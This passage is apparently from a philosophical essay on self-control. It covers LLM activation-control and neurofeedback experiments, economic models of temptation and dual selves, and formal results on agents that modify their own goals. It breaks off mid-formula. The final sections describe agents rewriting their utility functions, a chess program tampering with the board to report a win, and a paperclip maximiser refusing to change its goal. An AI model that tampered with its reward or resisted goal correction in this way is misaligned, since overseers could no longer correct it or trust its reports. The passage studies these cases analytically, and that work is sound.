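These results show convincingly that a model's representations can change while its output stays the same. In the terms used for Ben, the system is modular at that point. But a modular system doesn't necessarily separate its own parts. For example, the fair-weather resolver was also modular, but it took a friend's promises to reveal this.

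### Learning from labelled examples

Telling a model which word to think about makes the task much easier than human neurofeedback, where subjects see only a score. Ji-An and colleagues made the task harder by never naming the target. They gave models up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1 according to whether the model's activations were high or low along a chosen direction when it processed the sentence. They then asked the model to imitate one of the labels.

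When the model could write its own sentence, its activations moved in the direction Ji-An and colleagues had asked for. When the researchers imposed a random sentence, the activations still moved, but much less. The models were best at controlling the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and they did better with directions along which their activations normally vary a lot. The researchers conclude that models can control only a small part of what goes on inside them. This resembles the finding that people learn most easily to produce patterns of activity that their brains already tend to produce.

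The control was also rather imprecise. Examples intended to move the activations in one direction also moved them in others. For some directions, examples aimed at other directions worked better than examples aimed at the direction in question. So the labels often did not meet Campbell's standard for a control variable.

### Privileged access

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that the models could have succeeded without any access to their own activations. If the sentences labelled 1 are all about kindness and helping people, a model can continue the pattern by writing another kind sentence, and its activations will look moral because the sentence is moral. Imposing a sentence on the model doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may have been preparing to write a kind sentence of its own, and its activations may still reflect that plan.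 Lindsey makes the same criticism and admits that it applies to some extent to his own experiment, although he told the models not to write anything about the word.

Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own mental states that nobody else has. You can tell that you are hungry without looking at yourself, whereas other people have to go by your face or by what you say. For language models, Aoki and colleagues define a strict version with two conditions:

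1. An outsider who sees only the text that goes into the model and comes out of it can't reliably work out the quantity in question.
2. The model can access that quantity because its internal states encode it.

Song and colleagues illustrate the need for the first condition with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model can sometimes report correctly whether its temperature is high or low, but they found that it inferred this from the style of its own text rather than by introspection. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, it usually reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and a different model could guess the temperature just as well from the same text.

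Aoki and colleagues therefore designed a test that an outsider couldn't solve. They told a model to reply with the same sentence every time and to maximise a score, without explaining how they calculated it. The score came from a probe, a simple classifier they had trained on the model's activations to distinguish, for example, positive from negative sentences. One version of the score was 100 × p, rounded down, where p was the probability the probe gave to "positive". A second was 100 minus that number, and a third was random. Each session lasted 50 turns. A model that controlled its activations should drift towards "positive" with the first score and towards "negative" with the second.

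In tests of sentiment at the middle layer, all four models drifted towards "positive" with every kind of score, including the random one. Without the comparison between scores, this drift could easily have looked like control. Aoki and colleagues ran 120 statistical tests across four models, three kinds of sentence, five layers and two measures, and 45 showed a difference in the expected direction. But 24 of the 45 came from the sentences about sentiment, 19 came from a single model, and all the effects were small.

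They conclude that the models don't have reliable control. That is fair, but even after correcting for the number of tests, 45 positive results are far more than we would expect by chance, so something in the models was probably responding to the scores. They also point out that their test can prove that a model has this ability, but not that it lacks it.

Kendler and Woodward's account doesn't require privileged access, because an independent source of change could work without giving the agent any special knowledge of the state it changes. Shibata's participants changed their brain activity without being able to say anything about it. In experiments on language models, requiring privileged access is useful mainly because it rules out the simpler explanation that the model changed its activations only by changing its text.

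### When another model writes the sentences

Aoki and colleagues had shown only that Ji-An's results might have come from the text. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested this by using one model to write the sentences and another model's activations to determine the score. They used 42 scores, most of them hard to guess from the text, and scaled them so that the normal range was about 100 points.

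In the first experiment, five models each took both roles. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had changed its own score by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while the other three had hardly changed theirs.

But a model could do well at this simply by being good at finding sentences that raise the score. To allow for that, the researchers estimated how well each model wrote for others and how easily others could move its score:

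expected effect = average effect + skill of the writer + responsiveness of the scored model

Suppose the average effect is 6 points, a model's skill as a writer adds 7, and its responsiveness adds 2. We would then expect the model to move its own score by 15 points even without privileged access to itself. If it moved the score by 20, the extra 5 would be evidence of such access. The researchers found no extra effect clearly above zero for any model. An outside writer of similar skill did just as well, so the 24-point shift is not evidence of privileged access.

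In the second experiment, the researchers fixed the sentence and inserted it into the model's reply, so the model wrote nothing. Scores can still drift as a conversation gets longer, so they ran the same sessions with random scores and with instructions to raise or to lower the score. Suppose real scores, compared with random ones, push the activations up by 3 points when the model is trying to raise the score and by 2 points when it is trying to lower it. The 2 points common to both can't be control, because they go in the wrong direction when the model is trying to lower the score. The measured effect is the difference of 1 point.

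Three of the ten models showed an effect of this kind after 30 turns. It was 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero. Explaining how the score worked made no difference to the two Qwen models, but Gemma's effect appeared only when the researchers had explained the score.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model can learn from feedback to change its activations without changing its text. However, the effect is tiny, and the researchers acknowledge a gap in the argument. Random scores vary more than real ones, and they can't rule out that this affects a model differently when it tries to raise a score than when it tries to lower one.

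Comparisons between these models and people should account for the difference in training. Shibata's participants practised for three days, and their brains could change as they learned. The language models had only a single conversation, during which their connections stayed fixed, and they retained nothing they learned after it ended. A fairer comparison would let the models' connections change too.

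### From a representation to a belief or desire

A model can represent aquariums more strongly without believing anything about them or wanting one. The word "aquariums" on its own is neither true nor false, so nobody could believe it. According to the action theory, a desire disposes whoever has it to act, but in Claude Opus 4.1 the representation fades before it can affect what the model writes.

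Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied representations that come closer to beliefs. Suppose someone tells a model that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then asks it what the capital is. Representations of both Paris and New York appear while the model computes its answer, and the researchers call these competing beliefs. They could change the relative strength of the two by changing the prompt, for instance by attributing the claim to a more or less reliable source. When they strengthened one representation directly, the model gave the matching answer in 67% to 85% of cases.

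These representations are like beliefs in that they guide the model's answers, but "belief" is a strong word for them. A model might represent New York strongly because it is explaining why New York is the wrong answer. The researchers average over all of the model's reasoning to reduce this problem, which helps when the model mentions New York briefly but perhaps not when it rebuts that answer at length. The case for calling these representations beliefs would be more convincing if strengthening "New York" also changed the model's answers to related questions, such as which country is governed from the Eiffel Tower's city or where a traveller should fly to visit the French parliament.

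The strengthening was also done by the researchers rather than the model. Showing that a model can control a belief would require combining the two kinds of experiment. The model would have to shift its own representation while the text stayed fixed, and that shift would have to change its later answers. Aoki and colleagues went some way towards this by asking their models, after each score, whether the fixed sentence was positive or negative. These answers were one of the two measures in their 120 tests, and the effects on them were as small as those on the activations.

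Shibata's participants are a better case, since they actually came to like some faces more and others less. On the pleasure theory, this is at least close to a change in desire. But rating a stranger's face slightly higher is very different from craving cocaine as an addict does.

### Who starts the change

When a user tells Claude to think about aquariums, the change in Claude's internal representation begins with the user. The instruction controls the representation specifically and systematically, since asking for volcanoes would produce a representation of volcanoes instead. But the professor's announcement controlled the students' belief in the same way, and nobody would say the students had intervened on themselves.

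Removing the explicit instruction doesn't help much, because the user's question can still determine what appears in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the same passage with two different questions. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, the word "adjective" appeared in its activations while it was processing the passage. When they asked only for the next word, Claude still supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" didn't appear in its activations. Similarly, in all the feedback experiments, on people as well as on language models, the researchers chose which state to change and in which direction.

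It is easier to imagine a person going further. Suppose one of Shibata's participants learns what the disk measured and keeps practising until she can produce the effect without the scanner. A year later, she promises her brother that she will try to like his new wife, whose face she dislikes, and she uses what she learned to try. The causes of her promise are separate from whatever makes her dislike the face, and a scan could show whether her brain activity changed as she intended. Her attempt would be a self-intervention with an independent source, a goal and a measured effect.

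A language model could in principle do something similar, but it would have to shift one of its own representations because of a plan it had formed earlier, without a request from the user and without the representation itself prompting the shift. The shift could still count even though the model's training and the conversation helped cause the plan. To check that the plan was responsible, researchers would need to vary it separately from the rest of the conversation. Even then, the model would only have changed a passing state, which is much less than an agent does when it rewrites its own goals.

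## Choosing a model of the agent: one decision-maker or several

Suppose a scan showed that a woman had come to like her sister-in-law's face, and her diary showed that a promise to her brother started the change. We still wouldn't know whether the promise came from a separate decision-maker inside her or was just one more thing she took into account. Economists and neuroscientists have written formal models of self-control, some with one decision-maker and others with several. Because the models are exact, we can work out which observations would favour one over another, and when a person's choices would fit more than one equally well.

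### One agent who pays for self-control

A woman decides in the morning where to have lunch. She would rather have a salad than a burger, but she knows that at lunchtime she will crave the burger. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe such a person with two numbers for each meal. One number, u, is how much she values the meal when nothing else is on the menu. The other, v, is how tempting it is. The value of a menu A is

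U(A) = max[u + v] − max v

At lunch she picks the meal with the highest u + v. The last term is the v of the most tempting meal on the menu, whether or not she picks it. Her cost of self-control is that v minus the v of the meal she picks.

Suppose the salad has u = 10 and v = 0, and the burger has u = 4 and v = 5. With both on the menu, u + v is 10 for the salad and 9 for the burger, so she picks the salad. But resisting the burger lowers her utility by 5, so the menu is worth only 5 to her. A menu with only the salad is worth 10. If the burger's v rises to 8, its total is 12 and she picks it. The menu is then worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as a menu with only the burger.

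In standard economic theory, an extra option never makes anyone worse off. Gul and Pesendorfer replace this with a weaker assumption, that a menu formed by combining two others is no better than the better of the two and no worse than the worse. This excludes some believable people, such as someone who can resist any one dessert but not a large selection of them.

The woman has two rankings and acts on their sum, so nothing in the formula plays the role of a controller. The burger's v stays at 5 whether or not she resists it. If the formula describes Jill, she resisted cocaine at a cost but didn't intervene on her craving.

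Her preferences don't change between morning and lunch either. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz explained the wish to restrict one's own options by supposing that tastes do change, so an earlier self tries to outwit a later one. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that when temptation always wins, their model and Strotz's imply the same behaviour. But they can still say that removing the burger makes the woman better off, whereas on Strotz's view one self gains and another loses.

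Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, do include a controller. One of their examples is the Stroop task, in which a person sees the word GREEN in red letters and has to say "red". Reading the word is automatic, so naming the colour takes control. A control signal has an identity, such as "name the colour", and an intensity. Its expected value is

EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

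Shenhav and colleagues propose that the brain picks the control signal with the highest expected value. This is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, such as a right answer or an error, each weighted by its probability, minus the cost of the signal. An outcome's value includes its immediate reward and the discounted value of whatever the person can do next. The cost rises with the signal's intensity.

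For example, suppose a right answer earns 10 points and an error earns none. At control intensities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the chance of a right answer is 50%, 70%, 85% and 95%, and the effort of control subtracts 0, 1, 3 and 6 points. The expected net values are then 5, 6, 5.5 and 3.5, so an intensity of 1 is best. If a right answer earns 20 points, the values are 10, 13, 14 and 13, so it is worth trying harder, at an intensity of 2.

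This agent decides by a single calculation, but it still has parts. Shenhav and colleagues distinguish monitoring the situation, specifying the control signal and carrying it out. They assign the first two jobs to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and the third mainly to the prefrontal cortex at the sides of the brain. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* recommends the theory because it might explain how people control habits without "control homunculi", or little people in the head.

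Whether the signal counts as an intervention depends on what changed it. If the word and the colour pull the person towards different answers, the controller detects the conflict and increases control, much as a heater responds to cold. Higher pay also increases control, but the pay doesn't depend on how strongly the word pulls. Seeing her daughter could have had the same effect on Jill as higher pay if it made a day without cocaine worth more to her.

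### A planner and many doers

For many years Americans put money into Christmas clubs, savings schemes that paid no interest but kept them from spending the money before Christmas. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, explained such behaviour by treating a person as an organisation with one planner and a series of doers, one for each period of life. Each doer decides how much to spend in its own period and cares only about that period. Without restraint, the first doer would borrow against a lifetime's income and spend it all. The planner cares about the satisfaction of every doer but does none of the spending. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) included this model among the contributions for which Thaler won the Nobel prize in economics.

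The planner can control a doer's spending in two ways. It can impose rules, such as a pension plan or a ban on borrowing, which limit what a doer can do, as the rope limited Odysseus. It can also raise a number θ that changes what a doer wants. Shefrin and Thaler suggest thinking of θ as guilt, since a doer who feels more guilt gets less pleasure from spending and stops sooner. But guilt also makes the remaining spending less enjoyable, so a planner with a pension plan that the doer could not get around would leave θ at zero.

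Shefrin and Thaler quote Donald McIntosh, who wrote in 1969 that self-control is paradoxical unless the mind contains several "energy systems" with "some degree of independence from each other". Kendler and Woodward reached a very similar conclusion half a century later. But Shefrin and Thaler claim only that people behave as if they had two sets of preferences. Their evidence is that people manage themselves the way firms manage employees. A bank owner may trust her own judgement about who should get a loan but give her loan officer strict rules, and people likewise make rules for themselves. This is good evidence that people expect to be tempted, but weaker evidence that they have a planner, since Gul and Pesendorfer's lunchtime customer also restricts her options without having one.

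### How two selves can reduce to one

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, turned this picture into a game. A long-run self that cares about the future plays against a series of short-run selves, each of which lives for one period and cares only about that period. All of them agree about how pleasant the present outcome is. In each period the long-run self first chooses how much self-control to use. Self-control changes what the short-run self prefers, but lowers present utility for both. The short-run self then does whatever it now likes best.

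Fudenberg and Levine proved that this game is equivalent to a decision by one agent with a cost of control. The long-run self can foresee how the short-run self will respond to each level of control. It can therefore get any action it wants by paying the lowest price that makes the short-run self prefer that action. Call this price C. Once we know C for every action, we can leave out the short-run selves and describe one agent who maximises

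Σ δᵗ⁻¹ × [u(action) − C(action)]

Here u is the present utility of the action without self-control, δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over all periods t.

In the lunch example, suppose the burger gives 5 units of pleasure now and does 1 unit of harm later, while the salad gives no pleasure now and 10 units of benefit later. In the simplest version of the model, the cost of control is a constant γ times the pleasure forgone. If γ is 1, the cost of making the short-run self choose the salad is 5, which leaves 10 − 5 = 5. The burger gives only 5 − 1 = 4, so the long-run self insists on the salad. If γ is 1.6, the cost of control is 8 and the salad leaves only 2, so the long-run self allows the burger, which still gives 4. Gul and Pesendorfer's model gives the same choices and menu values, although it has one woman with two rankings instead of two selves.

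The proof needs several assumptions, including that self-control always reduces utility and that the long-run self can secure any action with a finite reduction. The second assumption fails if some temptations are impossible to resist. In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) report that the standard model is too sensitive to timing, since its predictions can change when we add periods in which nobody does anything. The problem disappears if the short-run selves look slightly ahead. But taking those selves literally is awkward, because their number depends on how the economist divides time into periods.

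Fudenberg and Levine say their dual-self model could equally describe a single self with two interacting subsystems. So how well a dual-self model or a single formula predicts choices doesn't show whether the self is divided or unified.

Choices can still reveal how the cost of self-control varies. Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin asked people to memorise a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. When the desserts were in front of them, 41% of those with a two-digit number chose cake, compared with 63% of those with a seven-digit number. With photographs, the figures were 42% and 45%, not a significant difference. Fudenberg and Levine infer that the cost of self-control is higher when the mind is busy. They also suspect that the cost is convex, meaning that each extra bit of temptation is harder to resist than the last.

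If the cost of self-control is convex, adding a dish that someone doesn't choose can change which of the other dishes she chooses. Suppose that, apart from the cost of control, broccoli is worth 20 to her, frozen yogurt 15 and ice cream 8, that they give immediate pleasure of 0, 2 and 4, and that the cost of control is the square of the pleasure forgone. With only broccoli and yogurt available, broccoli is worth 20 − 4 = 16 and yogurt 15, so she chooses broccoli. If ice cream is also available, broccoli is worth 20 − 16 = 4 and yogurt 15 − 4 = 11, so she chooses yogurt. If the cost were proportional to the pleasure forgone, adding ice cream could never make her switch from broccoli to yogurt.

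Even this pattern doesn't reveal a second self. *Uphill Self-Control* (Noor and Takeoka 2009) extends Gul and Pesendorfer's one-agent theory to allow convex costs. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini 2009) also studies an agent who faces temptation but is otherwise a "standard rational agent". According to Fudenberg and Levine, Dekel et al. attribute a similar preference for having yogurt on the menu to the person's uncertainty about how tempted she will be. So we may be able to infer from a diner's orders that her cost of control is convex, or that she can't predict her temptations, but not how many selves she has.

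### Bargaining between successive selves

A person could also consist of several selves with no planner above them. Shefrin and Thaler take from McIntosh a distinction between preferences that change over time and preferences that conflict at a single moment. The psychiatrist George Ainslie starts from change over time. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control* he defends hyperbolic discounting, on which the value of a reward falls quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. A simple version, with the delay in days, is

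value = amount / (1 + delay)

Suppose that every other evening a man can choose between a drink, worth 6 to him, and a clear head the next day, worth 10. He discounts each by dividing its value by one plus the delay in days. Two days ahead, the drink is worth 6/3 = 2 and the clear head 10/4 = 2.5, so he plans not to drink. When the evening comes, the drink is worth 6 and the clear head 10/2 = 5, so he drinks.

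Now suppose he believes that whatever he does tonight he will also do on the next three occasions. He is then choosing between four drinks, worth 6 + 2 + 1.2 + 0.86 = 10.06, and four clear heads, worth 5 + 2.5 + 1.67 + 1.25 = 10.42, so this time he doesn't drink. Ainslie calls this a private side bet. Tonight's self gives up a drink in the expectation that later selves will do the same, and a single lapse puts the whole series at risk. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, explain that a lapse can do so much damage because people remember their past motives poorly and so judge their own willpower by what they did.

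The man's desire for a drink has not changed, since tonight's drink is still worth 6, but his view of how much depends on it has. His belief that tonight sets a precedent is therefore most likely the control variable, and this belief could have causes unrelated to his thirst. But he may abandon it when he is thirsty by telling himself that a birthday doesn't count.

Ainslie's selves also exist at different times, so a bargain between them doesn't show that a person has two parts at once. He does want to explain how someone resists a temptation "while the person is paying full attention to it". He concedes that, on his account, a person's past incentives no longer determine a unique prediction of what she will choose, because her choice also depends on what she expects of herself.

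### An "I" that rewrites the equations

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) divides the agent into two levels. The lower level, or base, consists of physical states, written x, such as those of neurons and synapses. These states make up functions X, which turn inputs into outputs as neural networks do. The functions supervene on the base, because a rule b gives X for any x.

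Their lemma on epiphenomenalism explains why having such functions isn't enough. Suppose the next state of the base depends on its present state, on other physical quantities v and on what the functions do with an input d:

x(t+1), v(t+1) = p(x(t), v(t), X(t)(d(t))), where X(t) = b(x(t))

We can replace X with b(x), which removes X from the rule. Ohmura and colleagues conclude that X is an epiphenomenon, meaning it accompanies the physical process without affecting it.

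To avoid this result, they add an index sequence c, a list of numbers that specifies which functions to combine and in what order. A pair of such sequences gives the two sides of an equation. The lower level then adjusts itself to make the equation true. The model has two update rules:

x(t+1), v(t+1), d(t+1) = p(x(t), v(t), ε(c(t))(d(t)))

c(T+1), w(T+1) = P(c(T), w(T))

Here c stands for all the pairs of sequences in use, and ε(c)(d) is the error, or the difference between the two sides of each equation. The symbol w stands for any other quantities involved in changing c, and T counts the steps of the upper level. They call P, the process that changes the equations, "I".

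For example, let X₁ multiply a number by 3 and let X₂ add 2 to it, and suppose the current equation requires that the order not matter. Starting from d, adding first gives 3(d + 2) = 3d + 6, and multiplying first gives 3d + 2, so the error is 4. The lower level removes the error by reducing the multiplier from 3 to 1, and then stops. If "I" now replaces the equation with X₁ = X₂, the two sides are d and d + 2. The new equation creates an error although neither function has changed, so the lower level has to adjust the functions again. Ohmura and colleagues use this effect to explain how an agent starts an action. They treat the equations as something like beliefs and desires, so an "I" that changes an equation would be intervening on a desire.

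The argument depends on their claim that the index sequence doesn't supervene on the base. This is true of the base as they define it, which includes only the physical states that make up the functions. We can't tell from the numbers 3 and 2 which equation is in force. But any physical system must store the sequence somewhere. If s is the state of that store, then some rule g gives c for any s, and c supervenes on x and s together.

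The lemma then applies to the index sequence as well. We can replace c with g(s), just as we replaced X with b(x), and describe the whole system without mentioning c. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's own companion paper, *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory* (2026), gives a strong reason to accept this. It states that a neural mechanism determines how the index sequence changes and plays the role of the "I". If neurons do this, a complete description of the brain would include them.

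Ohmura and colleagues could answer that the physical details of the store don't matter, because many different stores could hold the same sequence. But many arrangements of neurons could also make up the same function, and under their lemma that makes no difference to the function's status. It seems better to reject the lemma's conclusion, because a variable that can be left out of an equation may still be a cause, as the temperature of a gas is. On Woodward's account, both X and c can be causes, and the model isn't needed to defend mental causation against the exclusion argument.

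The rest of the model is still useful. A thermostat's setting supervenes on the position of its dial, not on the temperature of the room. Similarly, the index sequence may be stored in one part of the brain and control another. This is ordinary causation between two parts rather than causation from a whole to its own base, and it is all that Kendler and Woodward need.

Whether the storing part is independent depends on what affects it. As written, the rule for "I" has no term for the base, so what happens in the base can affect "I" only if w carries the information. An "I" completely cut off from the base could not respond to Jill's daughter walking in. Ohmura and colleagues say that "I" draws on experience, and in the companion paper, neural activity can influence it. But if the base can influence "I", a craving might too, so we have to check whether "I" changes the equation only when the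 craving is weak, as the fair-weather resolver did.

### Evidence other than choice

Researchers often use response times as well as choices, but response times can also mislead. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 22 people had 750 milliseconds to choose between two pairs of images worth money. The original researchers had concluded that people control their decisions by settling for less evidence when a choice is hard, to answer in time. In the reanalysis, a model without this kind of control did better on a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.

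Brain damage is more informative because it can disable one mechanism directly. Shenhav and colleagues describe patients who had a cingulotomy, an operation on the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. Before the operation, the patients answered a difficult item in a Stroop-like task faster if the previous item had also been difficult, presumably because they had already increased control. After the operation, this effect disappeared. *Understanding cingulotomy's therapeutic effect in OCD through computer models* mentions another patient, with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, who could not report which Stroop items were harder, although healthy people could.

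These findings suggest that adjusting control depends on a mechanism that surgeons can damage, but they don't show that the mechanism has preferences of its own, as a planner would. Increasing control after a difficult item is also a response to conflict, so it may be only ordinary self-regulation.

Measurements of healthy brains point to separate stages too. *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* reports that people performed best when they expected both a large reward and a good chance that effort would earn it. Both expectations strengthened two electrical signals in the brain, one related to evaluating the cue and the other to preparing control. This fits a single calculation with several steps, which can also produce different styles of behaviour. People tend to respond faster when they can earn a reward and more cautiously when they face a penalty,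 and *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* traces both tendencies to the same cost-benefit analysis.

Fudenberg and Levine cite a 2004 brain-imaging study by Samuel McClure and colleagues that linked impulsive behaviour and long-term planning to different brain areas. But different areas can contribute to one decision, as they do in the theory of Shenhav and colleagues. The evidence for two selves would be stronger if one treatment changed how much people valued immediate pleasure but not long-term benefit, and another did the reverse.

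The models also differ about what happens to a temptation when someone resists it, and this is easier to test.

| Model | What happens to the temptation | What to look for besides choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gul and Pesendorfer | It stays as strong | Craving that doesn't fall when people resist |
| Shenhav and colleagues | It stays as strong, but the controlled response gets more support | Less adjustment of control when the cingulate cortex is disrupted |
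| Shefrin and Thaler; Fudenberg and Levine | It weakens because the controlling self changes what the other self wants | Craving that falls when people exert control, before they choose |
| Ainslie | It stays as strong, but more depends on resisting it | More lapses when people believe that tonight is a one-off |
| Ohmura and colleagues | It changes when "I" changes the equation | A change in the stored sequence that comes before any change in the functions |

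The last of these tests cannot be run yet, since Ohmura and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could intervene on the index sequence in a real brain. The tests that use craving assume that the numbers in the economists' models correspond to something people feel, an assumption the economists don't need to predict choices. If the assumption holds, the smokers who craved cigarettes less when they thought about the long-term consequences fit the model with a planner better than Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. A stronger test would offer smokers a cigarette, let them decide whether to resist, and measure their craving just before they chose.

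## Deciding whether to change one's own goals

A smoker who makes her craving fade still cares about her health, so she can judge the change by the same standard before and after it. Suppose she could instead take a pill that would make her stop caring about her health. She would strongly object beforehand but wouldn't mind afterwards. Taking the pill would be self-modification, a lasting change that an agent makes to its own goals, beliefs or decision rules. An agent that changes a goal also changes the standard by which it would judge the change, and it isn't obvious whether the old standard or the new one should decide.

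### Desires about desires

Frankfurt's second-order desires seem to solve this problem, because Jill can judge her craving by her desire not to want cocaine. Frankfurt was especially interested in people's preferences about which of their desires should move them to act. Course notes from Pomona College quote his contrast between a "wanton", who can have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one moves him to act, and an unwilling addict, who does care. Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict can sensibly say that a force other than his own moves him to take the drug. On this view, people have free will when the desires that move them are the ones they want to be moved by.

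But we still need a reason to treat the second-order desire as the right judge. If a third-order desire has to approve it, a fourth has to approve the third, and so on. Greenspan explains that Frankfurt stops this regress by requiring a clear-cut commitment at the upper level. That may be enough for Jill, whose commitment to her daughter isn't in question, but it doesn't help someone who is wondering whether to change the commitment itself.

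Greenspan also recalls that, when she smoked, she objected to being a smoker only because it involved smoking, which had ill effects. She would have been satisfied to drop the habit and keep the desire, if that had been just as easy. So people can want to lose a desire because of what it leads them to do, without minding the desire itself.

### Gandhi's pill and Paul's vampires

The article *preference stability*, on the website LessWrong, gives an example of refusing to change a goal. Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered, is offered a pill that would make him want to kill. He refuses because he expects that he would then murder people, which he regards as bad, even though he would approve of the murders by then. By the same reasoning, a machine that wanted only to make paperclips would refuse to stop wanting to make them.

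But Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill depends on his circumstances. The LessWrong user erratio asks whether he should take it if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a dangerous AI. Gandhi might then expect fewer deaths if he took the pill, so his present goals could favour giving up one of those goals.

Gandhi knows what the pill does, but *Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014) describes a choice in which people don't know what they are choosing. In it, you have one chance to become a modern vampire, who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Your friends and relatives have all become vampires, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. But you have to decide while you are still human, so you can't judge it as they do.

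Paul defines two ways an experience can transform you, both quoted in Friedman's *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (2015). An experience transforms you epistemically if it teaches you something you could not have learned without having that kind of experience. It transforms you personally if it substantially revises your core preferences or how you experience being yourself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives parenthood as Paul's main example, since new parents often reorganise their goals around the child.

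*effective altruism and transformative experience* (2021) adds that people's higher-order preferences may change too. For example, many parents come to prefer having had the particular child they had. Roseann might likewise enter the convent hoping to stay sceptical, and later be glad that she lost her scepticism. So a second-order desire isn't always a fixed standard for judging changes to other desires.

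Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. *Choosing to be changed* objects that this neglects a person's existing identity and her moral reasons. The objection seems right in Gandhi's case, since curiosity about life as a murderer would be a terrible reason to take the pill.

### Three ways to judge a new goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, treat the problem mathematically. Their agent chooses two things at every step: what to do in the world, and which utility function to have at the next step. A utility function u assigns a number between 0 and 1 to everything that has happened so far. The agent compares its options by their expected total utility:

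value = E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × u(hₖ)]

Here t is the present step, hₖ is the history up to step k, and the sum runs over all steps from t onwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. E is the average over the futures the agent thinks possible.

The formula does not specify which utility function to use or how the agent predicts its own behaviour. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the goals it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its present goals but assumes that it will keep choosing as it does now, even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present goals, but it predicts how it would behave with new goals.

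Suppose Lena plays the violin every evening, and a pill would make her love television instead. By the standard she would have after taking the pill, life with it would be worth 100. By her present standard, life is worth 8 without the pill and would be worth 2 with it, because she would stop playing.

| Kind of agent | Value of taking the pill | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 8 | Takes it |
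| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 2 | 8 | Refuses |

If Lena is ignorant, she values both options at 8 because she expects to go on playing the violin either way. She might take the pill because she sees no reason not to.

If she is hedonistic, she could do even better by taking a pill that made her value everything as highly as possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that this change is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. They describe a chess program that receives a reward for winning and discovers a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. If it sets its utility to 1 whatever happens, it has no further reason to play good chess.

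An agent could also combine the two standards. *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences* (2026) belongs to a line of work in economics that goes back to a theory by Douglas Bernheim and colleagues. In that theory, people give some weight to their present worldview and some to the one they expect to have. If Lena gives the new standard a weight of w, the pill is worth 100w + 2(1 − w) to her, which is more than 8 once w exceeds about 0.06. So even a small weight on the new standard would lead her to take the pill. But this assumes that a point on the new scale is worth as much as a point on the old one, which is hard to justify.

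### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem of Everitt and colleagues is that if a realistic agent begins with an optimal way of choosing its actions, it will go on choosing actions that are optimal by its original utility function, however it modifies itself. The proof works one step at a time. If the agent has chosen optimally so far, it won't choose a modification that would make it act worse after some possible next observation. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so such a modification would lower its expected utility by its present goals.

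A realistic agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for instance to calculate faster. It might also adopt rules that would work badly in situations it will never reach. And the theorem covers only changes to the agent itself. The chess program could leave its utility function alone and tamper with the chessboard program to make it report a win.

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by an agent's original goals, so they call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well. They add that designers don't have to penalise self-modification to prevent harmful changes, as long as the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present goals.

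The theorem also assumes that the agent always picks the best option and knows how each action would change it. The agent's utility must depend on what happens in the world, never directly on which goals it has, and its observations must not depend on its changes to itself.

Because utility can't depend directly on goals, the model leaves out some of Frankfurt's second-order desires. It can represent Greenspan as a smoker, since she objected only to the effects of her desire, but not someone who is ashamed of a desire and would want to be rid of it even if it never affected what he did. The theorem doesn't cover such a person, who might reasonably give something up to change the desire.

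The assumption about observations fails when others can tell what the agent wants. For example, the leader who would deter an attack by intending to retaliate has a reason, given his present goals, to acquire that intention. If Gandhi would take the pill to stop the researcher, he would do so because he can't bring himself to kill even when his goals favour it, a limitation that a perfect optimiser would not have.

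### Small mistakes and limited foresight

One might hope that an agent that is nearly perfect would be nearly safe. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this isn't guaranteed. They consider an agent whose choices may each fall short of the best by up to ε. In the worst case, the value it has lost by step t, out of what it could still achieve from then on, is

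loss = min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

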